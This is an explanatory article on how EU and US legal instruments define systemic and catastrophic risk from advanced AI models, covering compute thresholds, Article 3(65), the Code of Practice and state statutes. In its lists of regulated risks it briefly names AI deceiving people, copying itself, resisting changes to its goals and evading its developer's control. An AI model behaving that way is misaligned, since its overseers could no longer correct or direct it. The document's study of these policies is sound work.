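# How Governments Define Systemic Risk from Advanced AI, and What the Definitions Require

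## What governments are trying to define, and the instruments they use

Since October 2023 the European Union, three American states and two US presidents have each singled out the risk of AI causing harm on a scale that could threaten national security, the economy or public health, well beyond the harm from faulty products or unfair decisions. The EU calls this "systemic risk" in its AI Act, while California, New York and Illinois call it "catastrophic risk". The two presidents instead named the models that worried them, "dual-use foundation models" in Joe Biden's 2023 order and "covered frontier models" in Donald Trump's order of June 2026. South Korea, China and the United Kingdom have taken other approaches.

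The harms that concern governments largely overlap. A model might give a novice expert-level help with a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack with little human involvement, or escape its developer's control. Regulators take these possibilities seriously only for models built by a small number of companies, and people also use those models for homework and office work. So lawmakers have had to describe the danger posed by a popular, legal and useful product, though nobody has yet seen the worst forms of that danger.

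### Why the law needs a definition

A law on dangerous AI has to tie its duties, reporting requirements and penalties to something people can identify beforehand, such as a model, a company, an event or an amount of damage. If a law only told companies to prevent dangerous AI, a developer about to release a model would not know whether the law applied to it or what it had to do. An official who learned of an accident six weeks after it happened could not tell whether the company had missed a reporting deadline, and a judge who wanted to impose a fine would have to decide what counted as an offence.

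The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These deadlines apply only if an event meets the definition of a critical safety incident, so a company's engineers could disagree about whether there is a deadline at all.

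When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the state's RAISE Act, she objected that the draft would put "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to the law firm DWT's account of the final text, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

A government can sometimes act without defining systemic risk. In June 2026 the Trump administration required the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to one of its models, which had shown advanced cyber capabilities. But that decision covered only one company and gave other developers no general rule for predicting whether their next model would be treated the same way.

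### Models and training compute

In the AI Act, a *general-purpose AI model* is a trained network that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. An AI *system* is a product built around a model, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. The Act's better-known four risk levels, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out, apply to systems and their uses, and range from minimal risk to uses that the law bans outright. One of these levels, "high risk", covers things like exam scoring and recruitment software. Systemic risk is a separate category that applies to models, so a modest CV-sorting program can be high-risk without posing any systemic risk.

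To find the models worth regulating, most of these laws start from *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. For language models a common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts and the tokens are the word fragments in the training text. A model with one billion parameters and about 17 trillion tokens of text comes to roughly 10^23 FLOP. The European Commission, in its published answers on the rules for general-purpose models, uses that figure as its rough sign that a model which generates language, images or video is general-purpose. Make the model a hundred times larger on the same text and the total is 10^25, the level at which the AI Act presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones. The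 California and New York statutes reserve the term *frontier model* for models above 10^26. Elsewhere people use it loosely for whatever is near the top at the time.

Compute appeals to lawmakers because developers can measure it and can usually estimate the total before training ends. The EU can therefore ask a company for notice within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. But compute is only a rough guide to a model's capabilities, which are themselves a rough guide to the damage it might cause. The Commission therefore allows exceptions at both of its thresholds. A model trained with more than 10^23 operations may be too narrow to count as general-purpose, and a provider whose model exceeds 10^25 may argue that it doesn't belong with the most advanced.

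### A term from finance

"Systemic risk" is an old banking term for the risk that trouble in one institution or market spreads and damages the financial system and the wider economy. EU lawmakers adopted the term but gave it a different meaning. In the AI Act, it means a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. A model that helped someone start an epidemic could pose a systemic risk in this sense even if no bank was involved and markets had not yet reacted.

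### What each kind of instrument can compel

The definitions appear in texts whose legal force varies widely, so the same sentence can be enforceable in one and only a recommendation in another.

A **statute** is a law passed by a legislature. It can bind private companies directly, and a court can make them pay for breaking it. Under SB 53, for example, California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. But statutes are slow to change. California's Department of Technology can recommend a new definition of "frontier model" as the technology changes, but only the legislature can adopt it. New York instead gave its Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules as well as enforce them.

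A law's text can also change after a governor signs it. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes with the legislature, and signed those changes on March 27, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so commentary from before the spring of 2026 often describes a version that will never apply. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the original bill was about "critical harm", while the amended one copies its definition of "catastrophic risk" from California.

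An **EU regulation** is legislation that binds companies in every member state without national parliaments having to pass it. The term means something weaker in American usage, where a regulation is a rule that an agency writes under a statute. The AI Act is an EU regulation, and it also applies to companies with no office in Europe if they place a model on the EU market.

The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its provisions apply in stages. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on August 2, 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market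 access*. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, as Mätzler recounts in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November, the Commission was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

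**Commission guidelines** explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act. The Commission itself says they are not legally binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation. A company is free to read the Act differently, but the Commission will base its enforcement on its own reading, and the dispute might end in court. Most companies will probably treat the guidelines as if they were binding.

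The **Code of Practice** of July 2025 is a voluntary document that sets out specific measures a developer can take to show it is meeting its duties under the AI Act. A company that doesn't sign still has all of those duties, and has to persuade the Commission that its own way of meeting them is adequate. For the first year, the AI Office undertook to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

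An **executive order** is an instruction from the US president to the federal government. It can bind private companies only through powers that the Constitution or a statute already gives the president. Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), consists almost entirely of tasks for officials, most due within 30 or 60 days. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize compulsory licensing or preclearance, and outside parties cannot enforce it in court.

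The Congressional Research Service inferred in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that coverage may have gaps if major developers decline to take part in the White House's voluntary framework. Outsiders can't easily check how large those gaps are. The White House finalized the framework in August and, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), had not released it to the public by September.

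Executive orders are also easy to undo, because a president can rescind them without a vote in Congress. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law either. The order Trump signed on December 11, 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The Justice Department has a task force to do this. But according to *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, an analysis on the legal site JD Supra, a company's obligations change only after the Commerce Department refers a state law to the task force, the Justice Department sues, and a court grants an injunction.

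Congress could override the states directly with a **federal statute**. Senate negotiators were working on one in September 2026. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would put a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and displace state AI laws.

### The four questions

Whatever the instrument, a regime of this kind has to answer four questions.

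1. Which harm counts? This is the definition of the risk in the narrow sense.
2. Which models and which developers does the rule cover?
3. What do those developers have to do?
4. Who enforces it, and with what penalties?

It helps to separate how a law defines risk from who enforces it and what it requires, because governments can agree on one of these and differ on another. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) notes that the California, New York and Illinois laws all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. All three also use the term "catastrophic risk". But a financial regulator enforces New York's law, while the attorney general enforces California's. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois's law is the first of the three to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

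A regime can also leave a question open. Trump's June 2026 order leaves the second question to a classified process run by security agencies and addresses the third through a voluntary framework.

### The main instruments, October 2023 to December 2026

The table covers the EU and the United States. The Illinois law takes effect in two stages. According to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the parts on frameworks and audits follow in the second stage. The Digital Omnibus is a regulation that amends the AI Act. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, it mainly delays deadlines for high-risk systems, adds some prohibitions and makes a number of simplifications. The regulation also clarifies when the AI Office supervises a system whose provider also built the underlying model, and when a national authority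 does. *Artificial Intelligence*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), covers this division of supervision.

| Date | Instrument | Kind | Term for the risk or the models | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 | Executive Order 14110 (US) | Executive order | Dual-use foundation model | Rescinded January 20, 2025 |
| August 1, 2024 | AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 | EU regulation | Systemic risk | In force; duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
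| September 2024 | SB 1047 (California) | Bill | Critical harm | Vetoed; never law |
| July 2025 | Guidelines on general-purpose AI models (EU) | Commission guidelines | Systemic risk | In use; not binding |
| July 2025 | General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (EU) | Voluntary code | Systemic risk | In use; voluntary |
| September 29, 2025 | SB 53, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (California) | Statute | Catastrophic risk | In force |
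| December 11, 2025 | Order on a national policy framework for AI (US) | Executive order | None; directed at state AI laws | In force |
| December 19, 2025; amended March 27, 2026 | RAISE Act (New York) | Statute | Catastrophic risk (at first, critical harm) | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| June 2, 2026 | Executive Order 14409 (US) | Executive order | Covered frontier model | In force; participation voluntary |
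| July 6, 2026 | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Illinois) | Statute | Catastrophic risk | Mostly takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| July 27, 2026 | Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 | EU regulation | None of its own; amends the AI Act | In force |
| September 2026 | Senate AI bill (US) | Draft federal statute | Not settled | Not law |

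## Reading the EU definition of systemic risk

The EU's answer to the question of which harm counts is a single sentence, Article 3(65) of the AI Act. It is hard to read, because lawmakers joined some of its conditions with an unwritten "and" and others with "or". The wording on the European Commission's *Article 3* page breaks down like this:

1. The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models.
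2. It has a significant impact on the Union market.
3. That impact comes either from the models' reach or from harm, actual or "reasonably foreseeable", to public health, to safety or public security, to fundamental rights, or to society as a whole.
4. It can spread at scale across the value chain, which means from the model into the products and services that other companies build on it.

Parts 1, 2 and 4 are cumulative, so a risk that lacks any of them is not systemic. Part 3 only describes how the market impact comes about, and any one of its routes will do:

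systemic risk = specific AND market impact (through reach OR health OR safety OR security OR rights OR society) AND able to spread.

A grave danger to public health is therefore not enough by itself, and neither is a huge number of users.

The words "reasonably foreseeable" mean that a risk can qualify before anyone has been hurt. Article 3(2) defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. But Article 3(65) does not specify how large a "significant" impact has to be, and it sets no threshold for deaths or financial losses.

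### What Recital 110 adds

A recital is a passage at the start of an EU law that explains the law's purpose. It creates no duties of its own, but courts use recitals to interpret the articles. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110* page reproduces the recital on systemic risk, which is mostly a list of examples: major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes or economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It also mentions weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves. The closest thing it has to a measure of scale is its example of an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting a whole city or community.

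The list is expressly open-ended, so a harm missing from it can still qualify. Under the recital, systemic risk increases with a model's capabilities and reach. It also depends on factors such as the model's reliability, its access to tools and how easily someone could remove its safeguards.

Some of these examples don't fit the definition well. Older and weaker models produce plenty of false and discriminatory content, so it isn't obvious how that risk could be specific to the most advanced models.

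### What "specific" means

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A systemic risk must be specific to such capabilities, and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) distinguishes three ways of reading that requirement.

Under the strictest reading, a risk is systemic only if weaker models pose no risk of that kind. Hardly any risk would qualify, since older models can already give some help with cyberattacks or disinformation. Under the loosest reading, the risk only has to come from something the most advanced models can do, even if weaker models can do it too. Writing text would count, so almost any large-scale harm from a chatbot could be systemic.

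The middle reading is about the level of risk. A weak model that repeats a biology textbook and a strong one that coaches a novice through laboratory work both carry some biological risk, but the strong one carries far more. What matters is the difference

risk from the most advanced models − risk from less advanced models,

and this difference has to be significant. A risk that is high in absolute terms drops out if older models pose about as much of it.

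Hacker and colleagues prefer a more open definition but conclude that the middle reading is current law. That reading fits the recital's statement that risk increases with capability. It also explains why the Act uses benchmarks and training compute to identify high-impact capabilities, since these would be an odd way to test for a common ability like writing text.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), systemic risks are specific to the most advanced models, and a company can establish that its model poses none by showing that it lacks high-impact capabilities. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter wrote, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have duties concerning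 systemic risk. They also urged the Commission to declare that these duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

### The market, the value chain and safeguards

"Union market" sounds like it requires economic damage. The Act uses the phrase because the EU based the law largely on its power to harmonize the internal market. If the phrase means only commerce, someone worried about election manipulation would have to show that the manipulation hurts trade.

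Hacker and colleagues argue for a broader meaning, in which the market includes the rights and legal rules that constitute it. Article 3(65) refers to market impact "due to" effects on fundamental rights, which helps their case. They admit the wording doesn't settle the question, because a market impact still has to be shown, and they would delete that requirement. The requirement probably excludes little in practice. An epidemic or a long power cut would disrupt the market under any reading, so the argument matters mainly for harms to privacy, dignity or democracy.

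The value-chain element of the AI Act's definition concerns impacts that spread from a model to the applications built on it. The typical case is a flaw in one model that appears in hundreds of applications at once. This element requires only that the impact *can* spread this way. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also uses the term "systemic risk", but there the concern is spread from user to user.

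A company's safeguards don't exempt its model from the definition. When the European Commission decides whether a model belongs in the category, it treats safeguards as part of how the company manages systemic risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent. It therefore rejects the suggestion by Hacker and colleagues that a model with high-impact capabilities and near-perfect guardrails might pose no systemic risk. The Commission's position seems right, given that Recital 110 includes the possibility of removing guardrails among the factors that affect the risk.

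### How the Code of Practice makes the definition usable

Article 3(65) alone is of little practical use to an engineer. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns it into a procedure, Measure 2.1. Companies that sign the Code always assess the same four risks and then look for others.

The Code calls the four "specified systemic risks":

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.* The model enables an attack or accident, for instance by making a weapon much easier to design, obtain or use, or by making its effects much worse.
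- *Loss of control.* People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. Deception, self-replication and resistance to having its goals changed are among the possible causes.
- *Cyber offence.* The model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure. It might find vulnerabilities automatically or write the code that exploits them.
- *Harmful manipulation.* The model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

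A signatory can't skip assessing one of these risks just because it seems far-fetched, but it can still conclude after the assessment that the risk is low enough to accept.

To identify other risks, the signatory first lists those its model could pose under each of the five kinds of harm in Article 3(65), from public health to society as a whole. The Code gives examples, including risks of major accidents, discrimination and concentration of power, and risks to public mental health, privacy, the environment and economic security. The signatory must also consider research, incidents and near misses involving its own and similar models, and any relevant information from the AI Office or the EU's scientific panel of independent experts.

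It then analyses each risk on the list. The appendices on the Future of Life Institute page give three "essential characteristics", which are the cumulative elements of Article 3(65): specificity, market impact and spread along the value chain. Six more characteristics "contribute". These are that the risk

- grows with capability,
- grows with reach,
- can materialise faster than anyone can respond,
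- can trigger other risks,
- is hard to reverse, or
- lets a few people or events cause disproportionate harm.

The appendices don't specify how many of the six a risk needs or how to weigh them. They also list possible sources of risk, including the number of users, 14 capabilities such as using tools and evading oversight, and 10 tendencies such as discriminatory bias and "hallucination" (producing false information).

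Finally, the signatory decides which of the risks are systemic and writes scenarios for how each of those might come about. Where scientific knowledge is too limited for a full assessment, the Code invokes the precautionary principle and calls for signatories to consider current trends in adoption and research.

This leaves a lot to the company's judgement. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, objects that developers may define the risk as whatever they can measure technically and neglect fundamental rights. The paper discusses the Code's third draft, which listed risks to fundamental rights only for potential consideration. The final version requires every signatory to consider risks to those rights as one of five types of risk. But after doing so, a company can still decide that large-scale discrimination is not a systemic risk, a choice it does not have for cyberattacks.

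### What academic taxonomies include

Researchers who have catalogued systemic risks from AI list more than the Code's four. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) lists 13 categories of risk and 50 factors that contribute to them. The researchers drew these from 86 documents, which they selected after searching academic databases and screening 1,781 documents.

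Five of the categories (control, security, warfare, information and democracy) correspond roughly to the Code's specified risks. Another six (discrimination, the economy, the environment, fundamental rights, concentration of power and harm to non-humans) appear in the Code only as types or examples to consider in the wider search. The Code has no direct equivalent for the remaining two, failures of governance and irreversible social change, although it counts irreversibility as a contributing characteristic.

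The taxonomy is good evidence of what scholars worry about but weaker evidence of what the law covers. Uuk and colleagues adopted the wording of Article 3(65), but their search terms included "catastrophic", "existential" and "societal" risk from artificial intelligence in general. They did not check whether each risk was specific to the most advanced models, and they deliberately did not judge how plausible the risks were. They also noted that the harms in this literature tend to build up gradually and rarely have a single source. Such harms are hard to assess through a procedure in which each company examines its own model.

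*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) sorts the Act's examples into four categories: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, weapons and other threats to public health, and harmful bias. The Code's drafters made loss of control its own category and left bias out of their mandatory four, a choice the Act's text did not force on them. The AI company Hugging Face warned in its *EU AI Act* comments on the Code's first draft that concentrating on the drafters' categories would leave too few resources for risks better supported by recent evidence.

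### A worked example: the same dangerous medical advice

Suppose one of the most advanced models describes two common medicines as safe to take together when the combination can cause internal bleeding. Millions of Europeans use the model directly, and pharmacies and insurers have built it into their own apps. Nobody intended the error, but the model learned it and repeats it without caveats.

The harm to public health is clear, and a developer could foresee that a popular model would give some wrong medical advice. There is probably a significant market impact too, through the model's reach, the injuries, or the cost to hospitals and the companies whose apps passed on the advice. If the model gave this advice to only a handful of people, the harm could still be tragic for them, but it would be hard to call systemic.

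The easiest element to show is spread along the value chain. Each pharmacy that uses the model gets the same error, and a patient who checks one app against another may find the same wrong answer in both.

Specificity is harder to show, because weaker models also give bad medical advice and generally make more mistakes. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 test by Chelli and colleagues on systematic reviews of research, in which the hallucination rate was 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for its successor, GPT-4. Both models are now old, but the decline is still relevant, because if newer models are wrong less often, the risk looks less specific to them.

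There is a possible answer, which is that people may be more likely to act on a fluent, well-sourced mistake. Take those two rates as a stand-in for wrong medical answers and suppose, purely for illustration, that 10% of users act on what the older model tells them and 20% on what the newer one does. Then

older model: 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.040, or 4 harmful decisions per 100 answers;

newer model: 0.29 × 0.20 = 0.058, or about 6 per 100.

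The newer model is more accurate but also more dangerous. An increase from 10% to about 14% in the share of users acting on its advice would be enough to cancel out the gain in accuracy. Hacker and colleagues call this kind of argument "a narrow road" to treating hallucinations as systemic, and it depends on evidence about how people behave that a developer may not have.

Reach is already part of the market-impact element, so it should not also count as evidence that a risk is specific to high-impact *capabilities*, even if the newest models have the most users. If it did count, the specificity requirement would add very little to the definition.

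So this example probably doesn't meet the definition unless someone can show that the advanced model makes the danger significantly worse. A signatory would still have to consider it under the Code, which names risks to public health, hallucination and the number of users. But the signatory could reasonably decide that it is not a systemic risk. The answer changes if the model can do something weaker models can't, such as persuading patients over weeks of conversation to abandon their treatment. If someone used that ability on a large population, the risk would come under harmful manipulation, which every signatory has to assess anyway.

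### Is the definition circular?

Carey calls the definition of high-impact capabilities "recursive" because it measures advanced models against advanced models. A broader complaint is that the Act explains systemic risk in terms of these capabilities and the capabilities in terms of the risk.

The broader version is mostly wrong logically. Article 3(65) defines the risk partly through high-impact capabilities, and Article 3(64) defines those capabilities by comparing models, without mentioning risk, so the definition rests on something people can test. The harms in Article 3(65), such as an epidemic, can also be recognised without comparing models.

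The definition comes closer to being circular when officials classify models. Under Recital 111, thresholds and benchmarks should be strong predictors of capabilities and of the associated systemic risk. Yet a model with high-impact capabilities is normally classified as having systemic risk without anyone first showing that it poses a particular danger. The Act presumes that a model has those capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. If officials then cited the classification as proof of the risk, their argument would be circular. The Code helps to avoid this by requiring signatories to describe specific harms and how they might happen.

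Carey is right, however, that the standard is relative. Suppose the best models score 80 out of 100 on a test of hazardous biology, and a year later a new one scores 95. The older models are as capable as before, but they may no longer count as "most advanced". Hacker and colleagues call this the "moving target problem". The opposite problem can also arise, since some model will always be the most advanced, even if none is dangerous.

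The European Commission says it has no fixed level of capability in mind and accepts that the level will change. In practice, this may matter less than the example suggests. When a company contests its model's classification, the Commission compares the model with others at the time of notification. A model above the compute threshold also doesn't leave the category just because a better one appears.

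Carey also complains that officials can judge capabilities only after a model is in use. The guidelines partly address this by letting companies submit forecasts of benchmark results. They don't address his more basic objection that a ranking can identify the strongest models without showing what level of capability is too high.

### Does it leave out weaker but popular models?

This objection is harder to answer. Hacker and colleagues point to image models well behind the frontier that people have used to make fake nude pictures of real women. Carey points to a modest model built into critical infrastructure. These models can cause harm without high-impact capabilities, so on the Commission's reading neither harm is a systemic risk, however many people it affects.

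The best reply from the text is on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Commission can designate a model with "capabilities *or an impact* equivalent" to those of the most advanced models (emphasis added). A weaker model with enough users might qualify through its impact.

The company behind such a model would have to assess and reduce its systemic risks. But if those risks must by definition be specific to high-impact capabilities, and the model has none, the company would have nothing to assess. One possible reading treats an equivalent impact as a substitute for the missing capabilities, which gives the words "or an impact" some purpose but fits poorly with the wording of Article 3(65). Only the Court of Justice could settle whether that reading is correct.

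Another reply is that other laws cover these harms. The Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, however advanced their technology is. Its categories of systemic risk include public health and fundamental rights, so it could cover bad medical advice in a large search engine's AI answers. It wouldn't cover the same model used in a hundred small apps. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems would cover some of those apps, but Hacker and colleagues note that many ordinary chatbot uses are not on the high-risk list.

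Defenders of the definition can also argue that regulators have limited staff and should start with the models most likely to cause a disaster. Hacker and colleagues accept this as a reason to limit who has duties, but not to define the risk itself so narrowly. They propose that the Act define systemic risk by its effects and state separately which models it regulates. That would be clearer, and officials could acknowledge that a weaker model poses a systemic risk without having to regulate every small developer.

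It would not close every gap, because a model also has to be general-purpose. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that ESM3, a family of models that design proteins, could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier. The paper calls this a subjective judgement, and other researchers doubt that today's biological tools add much to the real-world risk. The largest version took about 10^24 operations to train, ten times the Commission's rough threshold for a general-purpose model. The smallest, which anyone can download, has only 1.4 billion parameters and falls well below that threshold. But even the largest does not generate human language, so under the Commission's guidelines ESM3 probably isn't general-purpose at any size, in which case a risk from it can't be systemic in the EU sense.

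## Reading the California and New York definitions of catastrophic risk

California and New York set numerical thresholds, where the EU uses only the word "significant". In both states, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. But a disaster can exceed either figure and still fall outside the definition if it doesn't meet the definition's other terms.

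### The California definition, phrase by phrase

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an online archive of AI laws, contains the full definition. Its structure is like that of the EU definition:

catastrophic risk = foreseeable and material risk AND material contribution AND (more than 50 people OR more than $1 billion in property) AND single incident AND (weapons help OR unsupervised attack or crime OR evading control) AND no exclusion applies.

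SB 53 doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material", and it sets no minimum probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance that a model contributes to an accident that kills 10,000 people might therefore count as a catastrophic risk, if that probability is high enough to be material. An even chance that a model contributes to an accident that kills 40 people can't count as one, and a higher probability wouldn't change that.

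A catastrophic risk can come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, so it can exist before the model is released. The developer's activity only has to "materially contribute" to the harm, not cause it. If a model gave a terrorist essential help with a weapon, the risk could qualify even though the terrorist released the weapon.

The casualty figure combines deaths and serious injuries, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries are enough. Some summaries, such as the comparison table in DWT's 2025 article, mention only deaths. Property includes intangible property, but a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count, since a large enough fall might otherwise have turned a minor failure into a catastrophe.

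The harm has to arise from a "single incident", another term that SB 53 leaves undefined, and the incident has to involve a frontier model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
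- evading the control of its developer or user.

The second item is narrower than it looks. A criminal who directs a model through a cyberattack is probably providing human oversight, which excludes the attack. The item also covers only a few crimes, and omits arson and manslaughter. Murder and theft depend on the offender's intent, and SB 53 doesn't explain how to apply intent to a model.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, objected that the third item, evasion of control, is too abstract. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis prepared for a vote in the Assembly, quotes the group's letter. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because a model's evasion counts only if there is a foreseeable and material risk that it will lead to harm above one of the two thresholds.

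Three exclusions apply. The most important covers information that anyone can get "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". Another covers lawful activity of the federal government, so a lawful military operation that uses a frontier model is not a catastrophic risk, however many people it kills. The last covers harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. For example, if a model only writes the maintenance reports at a chemical plant and separate control software causes an explosion, the harm is excluded. This last exclusion mostly repeats a condition in the main definition.

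The reasoning behind the list resembles the EU's requirement that a risk be specific to the most advanced models. A state working group had advised lawmakers to focus on *marginal risk*, meaning the danger a model adds to what people already face from older technology such as search engines. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued in its September 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, that each listed behaviour would once have required an expert. However, California doesn't ask anyone to compare models, because the comparison is already built into the list and the exclusion for public information.

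SB 53 defines catastrophic risk twice. The definition in the Labor Code provisions protecting employees who report dangers refers to "foundation models" instead of "frontier models". An employee of a frontier developer can therefore report a catastrophic risk from one of the company's smaller models.

### How California arrived at this wording

State Senator Scott Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, used the term "hazardous capability" in March 2024. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the term meant a model's ability to enable certain harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without it. These were mass casualties from a weapon, $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from autonomous criminal conduct, and other harms of comparable severity.

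By August, when the legislature passed the bill, the term was "critical harm". The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) kept the $500 million figure and still gave no number for "mass casualties". It covered a "series of cyberattacks" as well as a single one, and it applied even if the model only gave precise instructions for an attack. It dropped the comparison with what could happen without the model, but added an exclusion for information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

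Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, though not because of these figures. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by cost and size when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, still selects models by training compute.

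The draft of SB 53 that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2025 put the casualty figure at more than 100 people and the dollar figure at $1 billion in "damage to rights in money or property". The harm could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and it had to involve a "dangerous capability", which the draft defined separately to include assisting in a cyberattack and committing a serious or violent felony with limited human intervention.

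By September 2 the casualty figure had fallen from 100 to 50, which made the definition broader. Lawmakers narrowed most of the rest of the definition that summer. They removed "scheme, or course of conduct", dropped assistance with cyberattacks, shortened the list of crimes, and added the exclusions and the rule about share prices. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in September that the narrowing was meant to address opponents' concerns. The committee did not include the lower casualty figure in its list of changes.

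Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said the last round of amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and others. His testimony is in CalMatters' transcript of the September 11 hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

### New York's version

New York began with its own definition. As introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages to "rights in money or property". The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting with limited human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

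Lawmakers changed how the bill treated human misuse before they passed it in June. At first, a developer's activities only had to make it substantially easier or more likely for someone else to cause the harm. The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required those activities to be a substantial factor in the harm. It also required the other person's conduct to be a foreseeable and probable consequence of the activities, and one that better design or security could reasonably have prevented or mitigated. Lawmakers also changed "limited" human intervention to "no meaningful" intervention.

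The amendments of March 27, 2026 repealed and replaced that text. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, with differences only in punctuation, connecting words and the way numbers are written. Both laws have the same two thresholds, single-incident requirement, three kinds of model behaviour and three exclusions. New York also defines property as California does and has the same rule on share values.

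| Version | People killed or seriously injured | Money | Harm from separate events | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million of damage | Counts together for a series of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Excluded |
| SB 53 draft, July 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | Counts together within one scheme or course of conduct | No exclusion |
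| SB 53 as enacted, September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property | Must arise from a single incident | Excluded |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion of damages to rights in money or property | No single-incident rule | No exclusion |
| RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |

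The change widened New York's definition in some ways and narrowed it in others. It lowered the casualty threshold, added evasion of control, and removed the demanding test for human misuse. But it also introduced the single-incident rule and the exclusion for public information, and replaced a much broader range of offences with four named crimes and cyberattacks.

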